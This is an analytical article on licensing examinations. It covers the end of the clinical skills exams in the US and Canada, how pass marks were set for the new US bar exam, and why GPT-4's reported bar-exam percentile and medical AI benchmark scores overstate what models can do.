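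The announcement cited communication questions in Step 1 and computer-based case simulations in Step 3, but acknowledged that they did not replace the clinical skills examination. On Miller's pyramid, a question about how to break bad news tests whether a candidate "knows how" to do it.

### Canada follows within five months

Canadian doctors took Part II of the Medical Council of Canada's Qualifying Examination after at least a year of residency. *Cancel culture* (Touchie and Pugh, 2022) reports that 90 to 97 per cent of Canadian-trained candidates passed at the first attempt between 2005 and 2019, compared with 55 to 75 per cent of those trained elsewhere. By 2021 the fee was $2,780. *Licensing exams in Canada* (Smirnova, 2022) notes that the examination supplied 30 per cent of the Council's revenue.

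The Council cancelled the May 2020 sitting. It called off the October sitting with two days' notice, after 11 of 19 sites had withdrawn and the expected number of candidates had fallen from over 2,000 to about 1,000. The Council told CMAJ (2020), the Canadian Medical Association's journal, that the remaining reference group was too small to produce defensible results.

When the United States dropped its test, the Medical Council of Canada's *Statement in response to the USMLE announcement* (2021) stressed how Canada differed. In May 2021 the Council tried an online version of its own examination. CMAJ (2021) reported that on one day technical faults stopped at least half of the candidates from finishing, and the Council halted the sitting on 31 May. Ten days later, the Council's *The MCC ceases delivery of the MCCQE Part II* (2021) announced the end of the examination, citing the pandemic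 and the difficulty of delivering it. Candidates could now obtain the Council's qualification with an acceptable medical degree, a pass in the written Part I and twelve months of postgraduate training.

### Did the scores predict anything?

The best evidence comes from the Canadian study of complaints, in which Tamblyn and colleagues followed 3,424 doctors who took the clinical examination between 1993 and 1996. They counted 696 complaints that regulators in Ontario and Quebec had upheld against these doctors by 2005. The table shows how the rate of upheld complaints changed when a doctor's score was two standard deviations lower. A figure of 1.38 means the rate was 38 per cent higher.

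| Score | Relative rate of complaints | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical: communication | 1.38 | 1.18–1.61 |
| Clinical: history and physical examination | 0.98 | 0.83–1.16 |
| Clinical: problem solving | 1.02 | 0.88–1.19 |
| Clinical: overall | 1.19 | 1.00–1.42 |
| Written: clinical decisions | 1.51 | 1.25–1.84 |
| Written: overall | 1.39 | 1.14–1.70 |

Both supporters and critics of the examination use these results. Bowmer (2016), writing as head of the Medical Council, defended the examination in *Response to*, a reply to a letter attacking it. He wrote that communication and decision-making scores on Part II predicted complaints, but the decision-making score came from the written test. Smirnova argues that Part I predicted more outcomes than Part II, and cites a related study in which adding Part II scores to Part I scores did not improve predictions of how doctors'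 colleagues assessed their work.

Communication scores still predicted complaints after Tamblyn and colleagues adjusted for the decision-making score. But candidates passed or failed on the overall clinical score, which barely predicted complaints. Scores for history-taking and physical examination did not predict complaints, although complaints are a poor test of those skills because few patients can tell that a doctor has missed a heart murmur.

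The communication score was also much less reliable than the other good predictor, the written decisions score (0.41 against 0.64), and low reliability makes real associations look weaker. A rough correction for this raises their relative rates to about 1.65 and 1.67. Communication may therefore matter as much as clinical decisions, and the written test may have been the stronger predictor only because it measured its subject better. By the time the study appeared, the Council had already begun scoring communication in more cases to make the score more reliable.

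American evidence is thinner. Tsichlis and colleagues describe two NBME studies in which some Step 2 Clinical Skills scores correlated modestly with supervisors' ratings of residents, while scores for gathering information did not. They also suspect that the examination largely tested English, because an English test later required of foreign graduates had similar pass rates. That argument is weak, since two tests can have similar pass rates but fail different people.

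Critics also object to testing every doctor on the same general skills. *Is it time to rethink the MCCQE Part II?* asks why a future orthopaedic surgeon should have to counsel a patient on birth control, when no one can practise without a specialty certificate anyway. Touchie and Pugh, who are both paid by the Council, answer that specialty examinations differ and some have no practical part. They add that medical schools are reluctant to fail weak students, and that doctors who initially failed Part II were more likely to misprescribe opioids and sedatives.

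Defenders also value the test for its effect on what schools teach. After Step 2 Clinical Skills began, 40 per cent of surveyed directors of internal medicine teaching said their schools had given clinical skills more emphasis or time. A high pass rate can't settle this dispute, because nearly everyone would pass whether the test was pointless or had pushed every school to teach the subject well.

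### The United Kingdom leaves the stations to its schools

The United Kingdom, by contrast, made a clinical examination half of its new Medical Licensing Assessment, alongside a multiple-choice test of applied knowledge. (*Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar widening of tests for medical AI.) According to the General Medical Council's *Clinical and professional skills assessment (CPSA)*, medical schools set and run the clinical part for their own students in the last two years of the course. The Council, which regulates doctors, checks each school's examination against published requirements. It approved Leeds's examination, for example, in November 2023.

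Students therefore don't have to travel to a national test centre, and a fault at one school doesn't have to stop the examination everywhere. But approving each school's procedures doesn't put the schools' scores on a common scale, so a student who fails at one might have passed at another. Touchie and Pugh's worry about schools that won't fail their students also applies.

American schools have since moved some way towards this arrangement. *The Florida Clinical Skills Collaborative* describes how schools in Florida formed a consortium to assess clinical skills together. Osteopathic students' own practical examination has also ended, and *Conducting an objective structured clinical examination under COVID-restricted conditions* reports that a commission proposed accepting a school's enhanced attestation instead for the time being.

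*Effect of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Medical Student Performance and Evaluation Scores* provides early evidence on what written tests can replace. Students whose hospital training the pandemic had interrupted scored higher than earlier classes on Step 2 CK, but worse on the physical examination part of their school's OSCE. Lost practice probably explains the lower OSCE scores better than the end of the national test does.

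Researchers could make a more direct check by using Canada's complaint records to compare doctors licensed just before and just after Part II ended. At the complaint rate Tamblyn and colleagues found, detecting a 10 per cent rise would require over 50,000 years of practice in each group, more than twice the total in their study. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of dropping the examination from that of the pandemic, which disrupted the same doctors' training.

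## How the US bar examination moved its pass mark to a new test

American bar examiners, who test aspiring lawyers, also concluded that their examination left out much of the job. They wrote a new one, which ten jurisdictions first used in July 2026. (Most jurisdictions are states, but the term also covers the District of Columbia, territories such as Guam, and Palau, an independent country that uses the American examination.) Each of the ten had to decide what score on the unfamiliar test should count as a pass.

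### One score, different results

The highest court in each jurisdiction controls who may practise law there. About forty jurisdictions adopted the Uniform Bar Examination, which the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a non-profit organisation, introduced in 2011. OpenAI reported GPT-4's score on this examination in 2023. Half of the mark comes from the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), a set of 200 multiple-choice questions. Six essays make up 30 per cent, and two practical tasks, such as drafting a memo from a file of documents, make up the remaining 20 per cent. Scores run from 0 to 400.

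A candidate can transfer a score to any other jurisdiction that uses the examination, but each jurisdiction sets its own pass mark. NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026) gives marks for July 2026 that range from 260 in Alabama, Minnesota and Utah to 270 in Texas, with New York at 266. A candidate who scores 265 therefore fails in New York but can use the same score to pass in Minnesota. Foster and Gutowski (2026), in *Breaking the Cycle*, argue that such differences call into question whether the scores measure competence at all. That goes too far, since a test can measure competence well even when courts disagree about how much of it to require. But unless clients' needs differ between states, it is hard to believe that each court has found the minimum that clients need.

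Courts have also been lowering their pass marks. Alaska went from 280 to 270 and Colorado from 276 to 270, and FindLaw counts five states that made cuts in 2023. Since July 2025, Idaho has gone from 270 to 266, and Iowa and Washington from 266 to 260. Washington's supreme court wanted a mark equivalent to the one for the new examination. It applied the cut to everyone who had sat the old examination since 2020, so those who had failed with at least 260 could apply for admission without retaking it. ABA Journal's *NCBE offers scoring range on new bar exam* quotes Joan Howarth, a law professor who has written a book on lawyer licensing, as saying that pass rates in many jurisdictions owed more to "intuition, protectionist politics and tradition" than to the science of testing.

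Another dispute concerns how the essays are scored. Graders in each state rank them against one another on a six-point scale, and NCBE then adjusts the results to match the average and spread of the state's MBE scores. If those scores average 140 with a standard deviation of 15, a candidate whose essays are one standard deviation above the state's average gets 155 for them. Foster and Gutowski object that a candidate's result depends on who else sits the examination in that state. The adjustment removes much of this problem. Among stronger candidates the same essays would rank lower, but the higher MBE average would raise everyone's essay scores. The adjustment is inaccurate where a state's candidates are relatively better or worse at essays than at multiple-choice questions, because MBE scores don't measure that difference.

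### Choosing what to test

To choose the content of the new examination, NCBE did a practice analysis, a systematic study of what people in a job do and need to know. In 2019, nearly 15,000 lawyers answered its survey on how often newly licensed lawyers perform particular tasks and how important those tasks are. NCBE (2026) defines newly licensed lawyers as those in their first three years of practice.

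The result is the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination, which covers eight areas of law, including contracts, evidence and criminal law, and seven skills: research, writing, spotting and analysing legal issues, investigation, advising clients, negotiation, and managing client relationships. It lasts nine hours, down from twelve for the old examination. Two graders mark each written answer against set criteria, which partly addresses the complaint about ranking. Gayle and Acosta (2026) explain that NCBE wanted less memorisation and gave skills and knowledge equal weight.

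A practice analysis supplies evidence about test content, one of the five kinds of evidence in the joint *Standards* described in the first section. If new lawyers do research every week and hardly ever need some rule of property law, the test should reflect that. But a survey can't show that a question measures the skill it is supposed to measure. Candidates type their answers, so a question on advising a client tests whether they can write down what they would tell the client. In Miller's pyramid, that is "knowing how", not "showing how". Foster and Gutowski add that strict time limits and a small set of supplied materials make even the drafting tasks unlike practice. A list of important tasks also doesn't show how well a beginner must perform them.

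### Three days in May 2025

NCBE addressed that question at a workshop it ran with HumRRO. Schwartz (2025), who directs NCBE's work on test statistics, describes it day by day. The 84 panellists were practising lawyers, judges, law teachers and admissions officials from 40 jurisdictions. More than two-thirds had been licensed for at least 16 years, and over 80 per cent were working with new lawyers or had done so recently. They split into four rooms and reviewed partly overlapping sets of questions. The questions came from a full-length prototype that more than 2,000 people had taken in October 2024, about three months after sitting the real bar examination.

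On the first day the panel described the "minimally qualified candidate", NCBE's name for the borderline candidate. According to Smith (2025), NCBE's chief product officer, panellists often began by picturing an ideal lawyer, and the organisers had to steer them back to what public protection requires. The panel settled on someone who can provide minimally safe and competent services and needs little supervision on routine or uncontested matters. This person can spot the main issues in a case and draft an internal memo, but needs help writing to a court or judging how strong a case is. The panel then applied the modified Angoff method to the multiple-choice questions in two rounds, with a discussion between them.

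The description fits the licence poorly, because a new lawyer in most states may open an office alone and take on a contested case in the first week, whereas a new doctor goes on to years of supervised residency. Judges who picture a supervised beginner will probably accept a lower mark than judges who picture one working alone.

On the second day, the panel judged written answers using a method called paper selection. Like examiners at clinical stations, the panellists judged actual performances. They read candidates' answers to each question and picked two they considered just good enough to pass, without knowing the scores trained graders had given them. If the graders had given one answer 3 points and the other 4, the pass mark for that question would lie between the two.

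On the last day the panellists gave their limits for the Hofstee method, which NCBE used only to check the earlier results. Schwartz reports that the three methods "converged closely" and that outlying judges had little influence. His account gives no mark or failure rate from any of the methods, so readers can't tell whether the panel leaned towards 605, 615 or 625 on the new scale.

### Equating and concordance

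NCBE also had to relate the new scores to the old ones. Equating, introduced in the section on medical licensing, works when two versions of a test measure the same thing. Suppose this year's candidates do just as well as last year's on a set of repeated questions, which suggests that the two groups are equally able. If they average 126 correct answers on the whole test and last year's group averaged 130, this year's version is harder by four questions, so a candidate with 126 correct answers should get the same reported score as one who had 130 last year. NCBE equates the MBE in this way, so the drop in its national average from 142.4 in July 2025 to 140.7 in July 2026 (NCBE, 2026) means that candidates did worse, not that the questions were harder.

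The old and new bar examinations measure different mixtures of knowledge and skill, so their scores cannot be equated. A concordance links them more weakly, by matching scores that have the same share of test takers below them. Suppose 1,000 people take both tests and 500 of them score below 266 on the old one. If 500 also score below 616 on the new one, 616 becomes the counterpart of 266.

The two groups of 500 only partly overlap. If scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.8 across the two tests, about 102 people fail the old test and pass the new one, and another 102 do the reverse. Measurement error would cause some of this switching even if the test had not changed. Two versions of a single test that correlate at 0.9 would produce about 72 switches in each direction. The remaining 30 or so in each direction reflect the difference in what the tests measure. A concordance can therefore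 keep the failure rate steady while changing who fails, and the calculation doesn't show which group of 500 was less fit to practise.

The concordance also cannot show whether 500 was the right number. If a court originally chose 266 because a neighbouring state had done so, the concordance will still convert that score to 616 with great precision.

NCBE's data had a further weakness. The people who took the prototype in October had sat the real examination in July, so they had had three months to forget what they had learnt, and their prototype results didn't affect whether they got a licence. If this lowered each person's score by five points, the score that matched 266 would come out at 611 instead of 616, and candidates who had studied for a real sitting would find the new mark easier to reach than the old one. NCBE may have corrected for this, but its published descriptions of the concordance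 don't mention a correction.

### The recommended range

In November 2025 NCBE recommended that jurisdictions set their pass marks for the new test between 610 and 620, on a scale from 500 to 750. The Bar Examiner (2025), NCBE's magazine, printed a table that converts old marks from 260 to 270 by adding 350, so 260 becomes 610 and 270 becomes 620.

The ends of the range NCBE recommended correspond to the lowest and highest pass marks already in use. According to Schwartz, NCBE recommended a range because expert judgement varies and no single score perfectly defines minimum competence. But unless the panel's judgements happened to span exactly the interval between those marks, the old marks determined the width of the range, and the workshop confirmed that it was reasonable.

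Courts have mostly carried their old pass marks over to the new scale. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Decisions by Jurisdiction* (2026) lists 19 jurisdictions that had used the old uniform examination and had set their own new mark by May 2026. In 18 of them, the new mark is the exact counterpart of the most recent old one, including in Idaho, Iowa and Washington, which had recently lowered theirs. Oregon chose 615 for the first sitting and will then move to 620, the counterpart of its old 270.

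The disagreements between states have also carried over to the new examination, and there are a few new ones. A score of 616 earns admission in Maryland, but Texas requires 620 from anyone transferring a score. Kansas requires 266 from people who take the old examination there, but NCBE notes that the state will accept any new score that was a pass where the candidate earned it. That includes a 610 from Missouri, which corresponds to 260 on the old examination.

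### What the critics asked for

Deborah Jones Merritt, a law professor, told the ABA Journal that NCBE had published too little to judge the recommendation. She was the main author of *Building a Better Bar*, a study of what counts as minimum competence in law. California and Oregon had issued detailed reports when they set standards for their own examinations. Merritt wanted to know whether the judges had taken the examination themselves, how far they agreed, and how the recommended marks compared with current pass rates. She also asked how the advisory panel that reviewed the range had balanced protecting clients from poor lawyers against having enough lawyers to serve them. Howarth called the standard-setting work an "important positive", perhaps the first serious national effort, but also complained about the missing reports.

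Smith replied for NCBE that the workshop's panellists had each completed one of four overlapping samples of the examination. Smith added that the advisory panel had considered the workshop results, the concordance, the prototype data and the modelled pass rates together, and that jurisdictions had received fuller technical research than the public had. The reply answers Merritt's first question, but her point about publication stands, because candidates and law schools can't check research that only the courts have seen. By Smith's account, the advisory panel consisted of NCBE's board of trustees and the committee steering the new examination's introduction, so it provided little independent review.

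Foster and Gutowski press the objection about inherited marks. They see the old scores as a flawed baseline and want one national mark based on fixed descriptions of competent work. They also argue that a bell curve of scores means NCBE has designed the examination to fail a certain percentage. That does not follow, because a fixed mark on an equated scale lets any number of candidates pass. But their complaint about the baseline is hard to answer without the workshop's figures. If the judges had arrived at 616 working only from the questions and answers, the old mark would have gained new support, whereas a result of 600 would have left the courts to decide whether to keep it.

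NCBE published a longer report in May 2026, after a trial run in January. In a summary printed in The Bar Examiner (2026), NCBE says it used the trial to "validate—not re-derive" the range. It found that the scale was stable and that pass rates between 610 and 620 followed much the same pattern as in the prototype. This stability is useful, but the trial would have found it even if the mark were 20 points too high.

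### The first sitting

NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) reports that 2,640 of the 3,318 people registered for July 2026 finished. Equipment problems at the Washington test site kept 647 people, almost all of the rest, from starting. In the January trial, over 99 per cent of candidates had finished and technical problems had stopped nobody. Hill (2026), in *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund*, reports that 171 candidates took a replacement examination on 3 September and that the state offered others admission without one. The American Bar Association's policymaking body then called for more oversight of bar examinations, according to Law360's *ABA Seeks Bar Exam Reform Following Tech Failures*.

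These are the results for the six states, from NCBE's pass-rate tables:

| State | Mark, July 2025 | Mark, July 2026 | Passed, July 2025 | Passed, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 266 | 616 | 58% | 63% |
| Maryland | 266 | 616 | 63% | 69% |
| Missouri | 260 | 610 | 79% | 77% |
| Idaho | 270 | 616 | 81% | 80% |
| Oregon | 270 | 615 | 75% | 80% |
| Washington | 266 | 610 | 72% | 74% |

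The other four jurisdictions had very few candidates. Guam and Palau set their marks at 612, the Northern Mariana Islands at 615 and the US Virgin Islands at 616.

Only Connecticut, Maryland and Missouri can be used to check whether the conversion kept the standard the same, because Idaho, Oregon and Washington had in effect lowered their marks. The combined pass rate in those three states rose from 67 to 70 per cent. Over the same year, the combined rate fell from 73 to 69 per cent in the 32 jurisdictions that kept both the old examination and the same mark. No pass rate among those 32 rose by more than three points, but Connecticut's rose by five and Maryland's by six. This would be expected if forgetting and low stakes had lowered the prototype scores and made the new marks slightly too easy. However, three states are a small sample, and Missouri's small fall fits a conversion that left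 the standard unchanged almost as well.

A change of content would also help repeat candidates, because some people who failed the old test will pass the new one, as in the concordance example. In Maryland, the pass rate for repeat candidates rose from 26 to 40 per cent. But the rate for first-time candidates also rose, from 76 to 85 per cent, and the change of content does not explain that unless Maryland's graduates are unusually good at the new skills.

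### California's replacement test

California had already run into trouble when it changed its test without a sound link to the old one. In February 2025 it replaced the MBE with its own multiple-choice questions. ABA Journal's *Multistate Bar Examination mean score inches up for February exam* (2026) calls the examination "ill-fated". Candidates sitting it online or at test centres faced crashes, delays and lost answers. Two months later, the State Bar of California disclosed that its testing consultants had drafted 23 of the 171 scored multiple-choice questions with the help of AI.

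Equating can correct for hard questions, but not for screens that freeze for only some candidates. After this happened in California's February 2025 exam, the state's supreme court set the pass mark at 534 raw points, below the 560 that the testing consultants had recommended, and let the State Bar estimate missing answers from the ones candidates had given. About 56 per cent passed. The state then went back to the MBE, and 31 per cent passed in February 2026. The court had good reason to be lenient with candidates whose computers had failed, but a pass in 2025 may not mean the same as a pass in 2026, and no statistical adjustment can now establish the difference.

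### Do bar scores predict good lawyering?

The "outcome validity" of the new examination is not yet known. NCBE (2025) listed it among the subjects still to be studied when it announced the recommended range. The evidence on older bar examinations is thinner than the evidence on medical licensing.

In 2023 Jason Scott, Stephen Goggin and colleagues compared newly admitted lawyers' scores on Nevada's bar examination with ratings by supervisors, peers and judges. They found little relationship between the ratings and either the multiple-choice or the essay scores. As with the doctors in the mortality studies, everyone in the sample had passed, which weakens any association. Ratings by colleagues are also noisy, so the study could easily have missed a small true effect.

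Studies of professional discipline give the examination more support. In 2019 Robert Anderson and Derek Muller found that California lawyers with weaker bar results were more likely to face discipline or lose their licences, and predicted that a lower pass mark would lead to more misconduct. Their public data were imperfect, and they described the predictive power of their measures as modest. Lawyers with weak results may also work in small practices with little support, where complaints are more common regardless of what the lawyer knows.

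In the 1980s, four states that had let some law graduates practise without a bar examination began requiring all graduates to pass one. Kyle Rozema studied the effect of this change on discipline and found in 2021 that, during their first ten years in practice, lawyers admitted without an examination received public sanctions at about the same rate as lawyers who had passed one. Small differences appeared after that, and somewhat larger ones after twenty years. If the examination kept out people who lacked the knowledge to practise, its effect should be greatest among beginners, so the later differences are hard to attribute to the test. Discipline is also a rough measure of competence, because authorities more often punish lawyers for neglecting clients or mishandling their money than for getting the law wrong.

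## What GPT-4's bar examination percentile compared

When OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Examination, the older test described in the previous section. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the score as 298 out of 400, at about the 90th percentile of test takers. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, which OpenAI put at about the 10th percentile. OpenAI did not say which test takers the percentiles were based on.

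### How GPT-4 sat the examination

OpenAI left the test to four outside researchers, including Katz and Bommarito, who reported it in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024). Another of the four, Pablo Arredondo, had co-founded Casetext, which was already selling a legal assistant built on GPT-4, according to LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023).

For the multiple-choice half, the researchers used a full-length practice examination from NCBE. They ran it three times with each combination of prompt and settings and averaged the results. GPT-4 answered 75.7 per cent of the questions correctly, against an average of 68.0 per cent for human candidates.

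The researchers used the July 2022 questions for the written half. They gave GPT-4 each part of a question separately because it wrote fuller answers that way, whereas a human candidate gets the whole question at once and has to divide up the time. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a licensed lawyer, agreed on marks by comparing the answers with "good" ones that states publish from real candidates. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the practical tasks.

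That is 70 per cent of the available marks, so the researchers credited GPT-4 with 140 of the 200 points for written work. Adding 157 for multiple choice gave 297, one point below OpenAI's figure. In the real examination, NCBE's adjustment instead depends on how a mark compares with the state's average. With the figures from the previous section's example, a mark of 4.2 would become 155 if it were one standard deviation above the average, and 140 if it equalled the average.

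Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, also objects to the marking. The two markers had no official rubric, reported no training in grading bar examinations, and knew they were reading a model's answers. They did show samples to other lawyers, who gave the same or higher marks. But Martínez also points out that, in OpenAI's own results, GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on three other writing tests. One was the essay section of an American graduate admissions test, where both models scored at about the 54th percentile.

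### Where the 90th percentile came from

NCBE does not publish percentiles for the Uniform Bar Examination. OpenAI cited score distributions for the other examinations in its report but none for this one. In a footnote to an early draft, Katz and colleagues wrote that GPT-4's score approached the 90th percentile on a chart "from a recent exam administration". Martínez found charts from Illinois that might explain the figure. The state published percentiles for its own, similar examination until it adopted the uniform one in 2019. A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on the February 2019 chart but at the 70th on the July 2018 chart.

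Most American law graduates first sit the bar examination in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. According to NCBE (2026), the national average multiple-choice score was 131.2 in February 2026, 9.5 points below the average for the following July.

An invented example shows how much a model's percentile depends on the group it is compared with. The pass mark is 270 and the model scores 285. The columns count the people in each score range, and the model's percentile is the share of the group who scored below 285.

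| Group | Below 270 | 270–284 | 285 or more | Model's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 February takers | 60 | 20 | 20 | 80th |
| 100 July takers | 34 | 24 | 42 | 58th |
| The 80 July takers sitting for the first time | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50th |
| The 60 of those 80 who passed | 0 | 20 | 40 | 33rd |

The model's answers are the same in every row. Each change of group removes mostly people who scored below it, so its percentile falls.

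Martínez's figures for GPT-4 follow the same pattern:

| Group | Whole examination | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from the Illinois charts. The other two are estimates, which assume that scores follow a bell curve with the published average for first-time takers and a spread inferred from other data, including New York's pass rate. Of every 100 first-time takers, about 62 scored below GPT-4, and about 31 scored below 270, the commonest pass mark at the time. Without those 31, GPT-4 is ahead of 31 of the remaining 69, or 45 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives 48th, which matches its estimate for a score of 300.)

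The 15th-percentile figure for the written half is probably a little too low. Martínez excluded everyone with a written score below 135, half of 270, but people with weak essays can still pass if their multiple-choice scores are high enough. If scores on the two halves correlate at 0.8, GPT-4's written score is at about the 18th percentile among everyone who passed overall.

The doubt about the 140 points matters more. Martínez calculates that a written score nine points lower would move GPT-4 from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers to the 24th. A score of 155, as in the conversion example above, would put it at the 74th.

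Changing the prompt changed the multiple-choice result almost as much. Martínez reproduced the original accuracy with the original prompts. GPT-4 got 70.9 per cent right with a bare instruction to answer the question, and 79.5 per cent when the prompt included sample questions and worked answers. Among people who passed, those scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

Katz and colleagues rejected the re-evaluation's conclusion when it first appeared, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Most readers of OpenAI's claim would not guess that the comparison group consisted largely of people who had already failed, although the wording was literally defensible, since people who sit the examination in February are test takers. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as saying that the fairest comparison is with first-time takers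 or, for a claim about actual lawyers, with those who passed. Even those who passed are at the very start of their careers. No comparison with any of the four groups could support a claim about top lawyers, and experienced lawyers might do worse than new graduates on an examination they last studied for twenty years ago.

### Does the same score mean the same thing?

Choosing a better norm group does not help if the examination measures something different in models. Comparing groups requires what psychologists call measurement invariance. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) defines it formally as F(x | w, v) = F(x | w), where x is the score, w is the ability or trait behind it, v is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. Test takers with the same ability should have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to.

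Suppose that in one group the average score is 10 + 2 × ability, and in another it is 4 + 2 × ability. An extra unit of ability adds two points in both groups, so the test ranks people correctly within each. This equal gain is a weaker form of the condition, called metric invariance. But a score of 16 indicates an ability of 3 in the first group and 6 in the second, so comparing scores across the groups gives the wrong answer.

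Test developers check individual questions for differential item functioning, which occurs when people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. They usually compare the groups' success on each question among candidates with the same total score. For instance, a contracts question that depends on the rules of baseball might be harder for candidates who grew up abroad. In the simple model from the first section, the question would have a different difficulty b for each group. If b is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, candidates of ability 0.5 have a 62 per cent chance of answering correctly in the first group and a 38 per cent chance in the second. When a question shows such a difference, reviewers decide whether it comes from something the test is meant to measure.

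GPT-4's results by subject are weak evidence of differences of this kind. Human candidates find contracts and torts (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) about equally hard, averaging 70 and 71 per cent according to Katz and colleagues. GPT-4 got 88 per cent in contracts and 65 per cent in torts. Some of that gap could be chance, because each subject had fewer than 30 questions, and many law graduates are also much better at one subject than another. One test taker's results can't show whether questions work differently for a whole population.

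*Psychometric Alignment* (2024) describes a way to test this with many models. Researchers estimate each question's difficulty once from people's answers and once from models' answers, then correlate the two sets of estimates. In the paper's simulations, the correlation fell as more questions functioned differently for people and models, even when the two groups had similar abilities. Like matching candidates by total score, this method can miss inflated scores. If long exposure to examination questions made every question easier for models by the same amount, the correlation would stay high and no single question would stand out, but the models' scores would overstate their legal ability.

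Personality questionnaires provide the clearest evidence that human tests can work differently in models. They often include opposite questions about the same trait, such as whether someone is talkative and whether they are quiet. *GYROval* (2026) reports a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. Scores on the two kinds of item were negatively correlated in people (−0.69 to −0.82), as they should be, but positively correlated in models (+0.61 to +0.81), so models that agreed with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite. Response bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9 to 16 per cent in people's.

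Bar questions have right answers, so a habit of agreeing can't inflate a bar score the way it can inflate a questionnaire score. The questionnaire results are still a reason not to assume that the bar examination works for models, but they don't show that it fails.

Roschelle, in *Stop Judging AI Using Human Exams*, explains why the assumption is risky. Exam developers try out questions on people and discard those that don't separate stronger candidates from weaker ones, so they never learn whether the remaining questions also separate stronger models from weaker ones. But Roschelle goes too far in expecting such tests to distinguish poorly between better and worse models, because successive OpenAI models scored 34, 45, 49 and 76 per cent on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam.

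Researchers disagree about how strictly to require measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) treats it as necessary for any valid comparison between populations. *GYROval* notes that some cross-cultural researchers consider full invariance an excessive requirement, and that a well-known index of human values does not meet it across countries. Some departure from invariance may be tolerable when the gap between two groups is large. The percentile claim depended on a precise position among people, so it could tolerate little error of this kind.

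### A pass is a pass

One reply is that GPT-4 passed whatever its percentile, because a pass mark is a fixed standard that February's weaker candidates can't affect. Pass marks in the states Katz and colleagues considered ranged from 260 to 273. GPT-4 scored 157 on multiple choice, so it needed 116 on the written half to pass in all of them, and the researchers gave it 140. In a state with an average written score of 140 and a standard deviation of 15, 116 would be a very poor result. Martínez accepts that GPT-4 would have failed only if the marking was wildly inaccurate.

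The result shows that in early 2023 a model could recall and apply enough general American law to reach the passing score in every state. Its predecessor had fallen at least 47 points short, so this was a large advance regardless of the dispute over percentiles.

But a court doesn't license a person on the score alone. Candidates have typically spent seven years in higher education, three of them studying law, and a model can reach the pass mark without the skills they learned there, as with the surgeon's written test in the first section. The reply avoids the problem of the norm group, but concluding that a system with a passing score is minimally competent to practise still requires measurement invariance.

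### Legal tests in 2025 and 2026

Newer models answer bar questions much more accurately than GPT-4 did. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026), a press release from a company that sells legal AI, reports a test on 200 multiple-choice bar questions. ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got between 88.5 and 93.5 per cent right, and Descrybe's own system got them all right. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the top three models in October 2026 scored about 88.5 per cent, within 0.3 points of one another, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026).

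Scores on such tasks seem to be a poor guide to how models do on longer legal work. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, compares ten large models, including the company's own. The models scored between 76.8 and 84.3 per cent on LegalBench, and between 55.5 and 86.9 on an agent benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey. The model with the highest LegalBench score came last on Harvey's benchmark, while the model with the lowest LegalBench score reached 83.1.

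Researchers have also improved the marking of open-ended answers. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compared models' answers with those of the top-scoring human candidate in an Indian examination that qualifies lawyers to file cases in the Supreme Court. Five lawyers who held the qualification marked the anonymous scripts in random order against a detailed rubric. This procedure addresses most of the objections to the marking of GPT-4's essays.

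In a study described by Stanford University (2026), 16 law professors made nearly 3,000 blind comparisons between answers for contract-law students, some written by AI and some by other professors, and preferred the AI's answer 75 per cent of the time. This comes much closer to comparing AI with experts than GPT-4's percentile did, because the experts answered the same questions as the AI. However, a preference does not prove that an answer is correct, and 3,000 judgements from 16 people are weaker evidence than 3,000 independent ones.

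People with a legal problem often need to know where to get help as well as what the law says. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports a test of 23 models on everyday civil problems. The models were better at explaining the law than at directing people to local services, for which they met only 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria.

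## Medical AI from licensing questions to simulated patients

In medicine, as in law, developers first tested AI models on questions from licensing examinations. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard benchmark, MedQA, which draws on real and mock examinations publicly available online. The English part has 12,723 USMLE-style questions, including 1,273 for testing. Each has four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent, and the best system of 2020 scored 36.7. Google's Flan-PaLM reached 67.6 per cent in late 2022, its Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5 the following spring, and OpenAI's o1-preview reached about 96 in late 2024. MedQA is now saturated, meaning that the leading models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them.

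Google described Med-PaLM, a medical version of Flan-PaLM, as the first AI system to exceed the pass mark on such questions, which it took to be 60 per cent. But nobody has set a pass mark for this collection of questions or equated it with any version of the real examination. Jin and colleagues also deleted one wrong option from each question. Someone who knows half the answers and guesses the rest would average 60 per cent with five options and 62.5 per cent with four.

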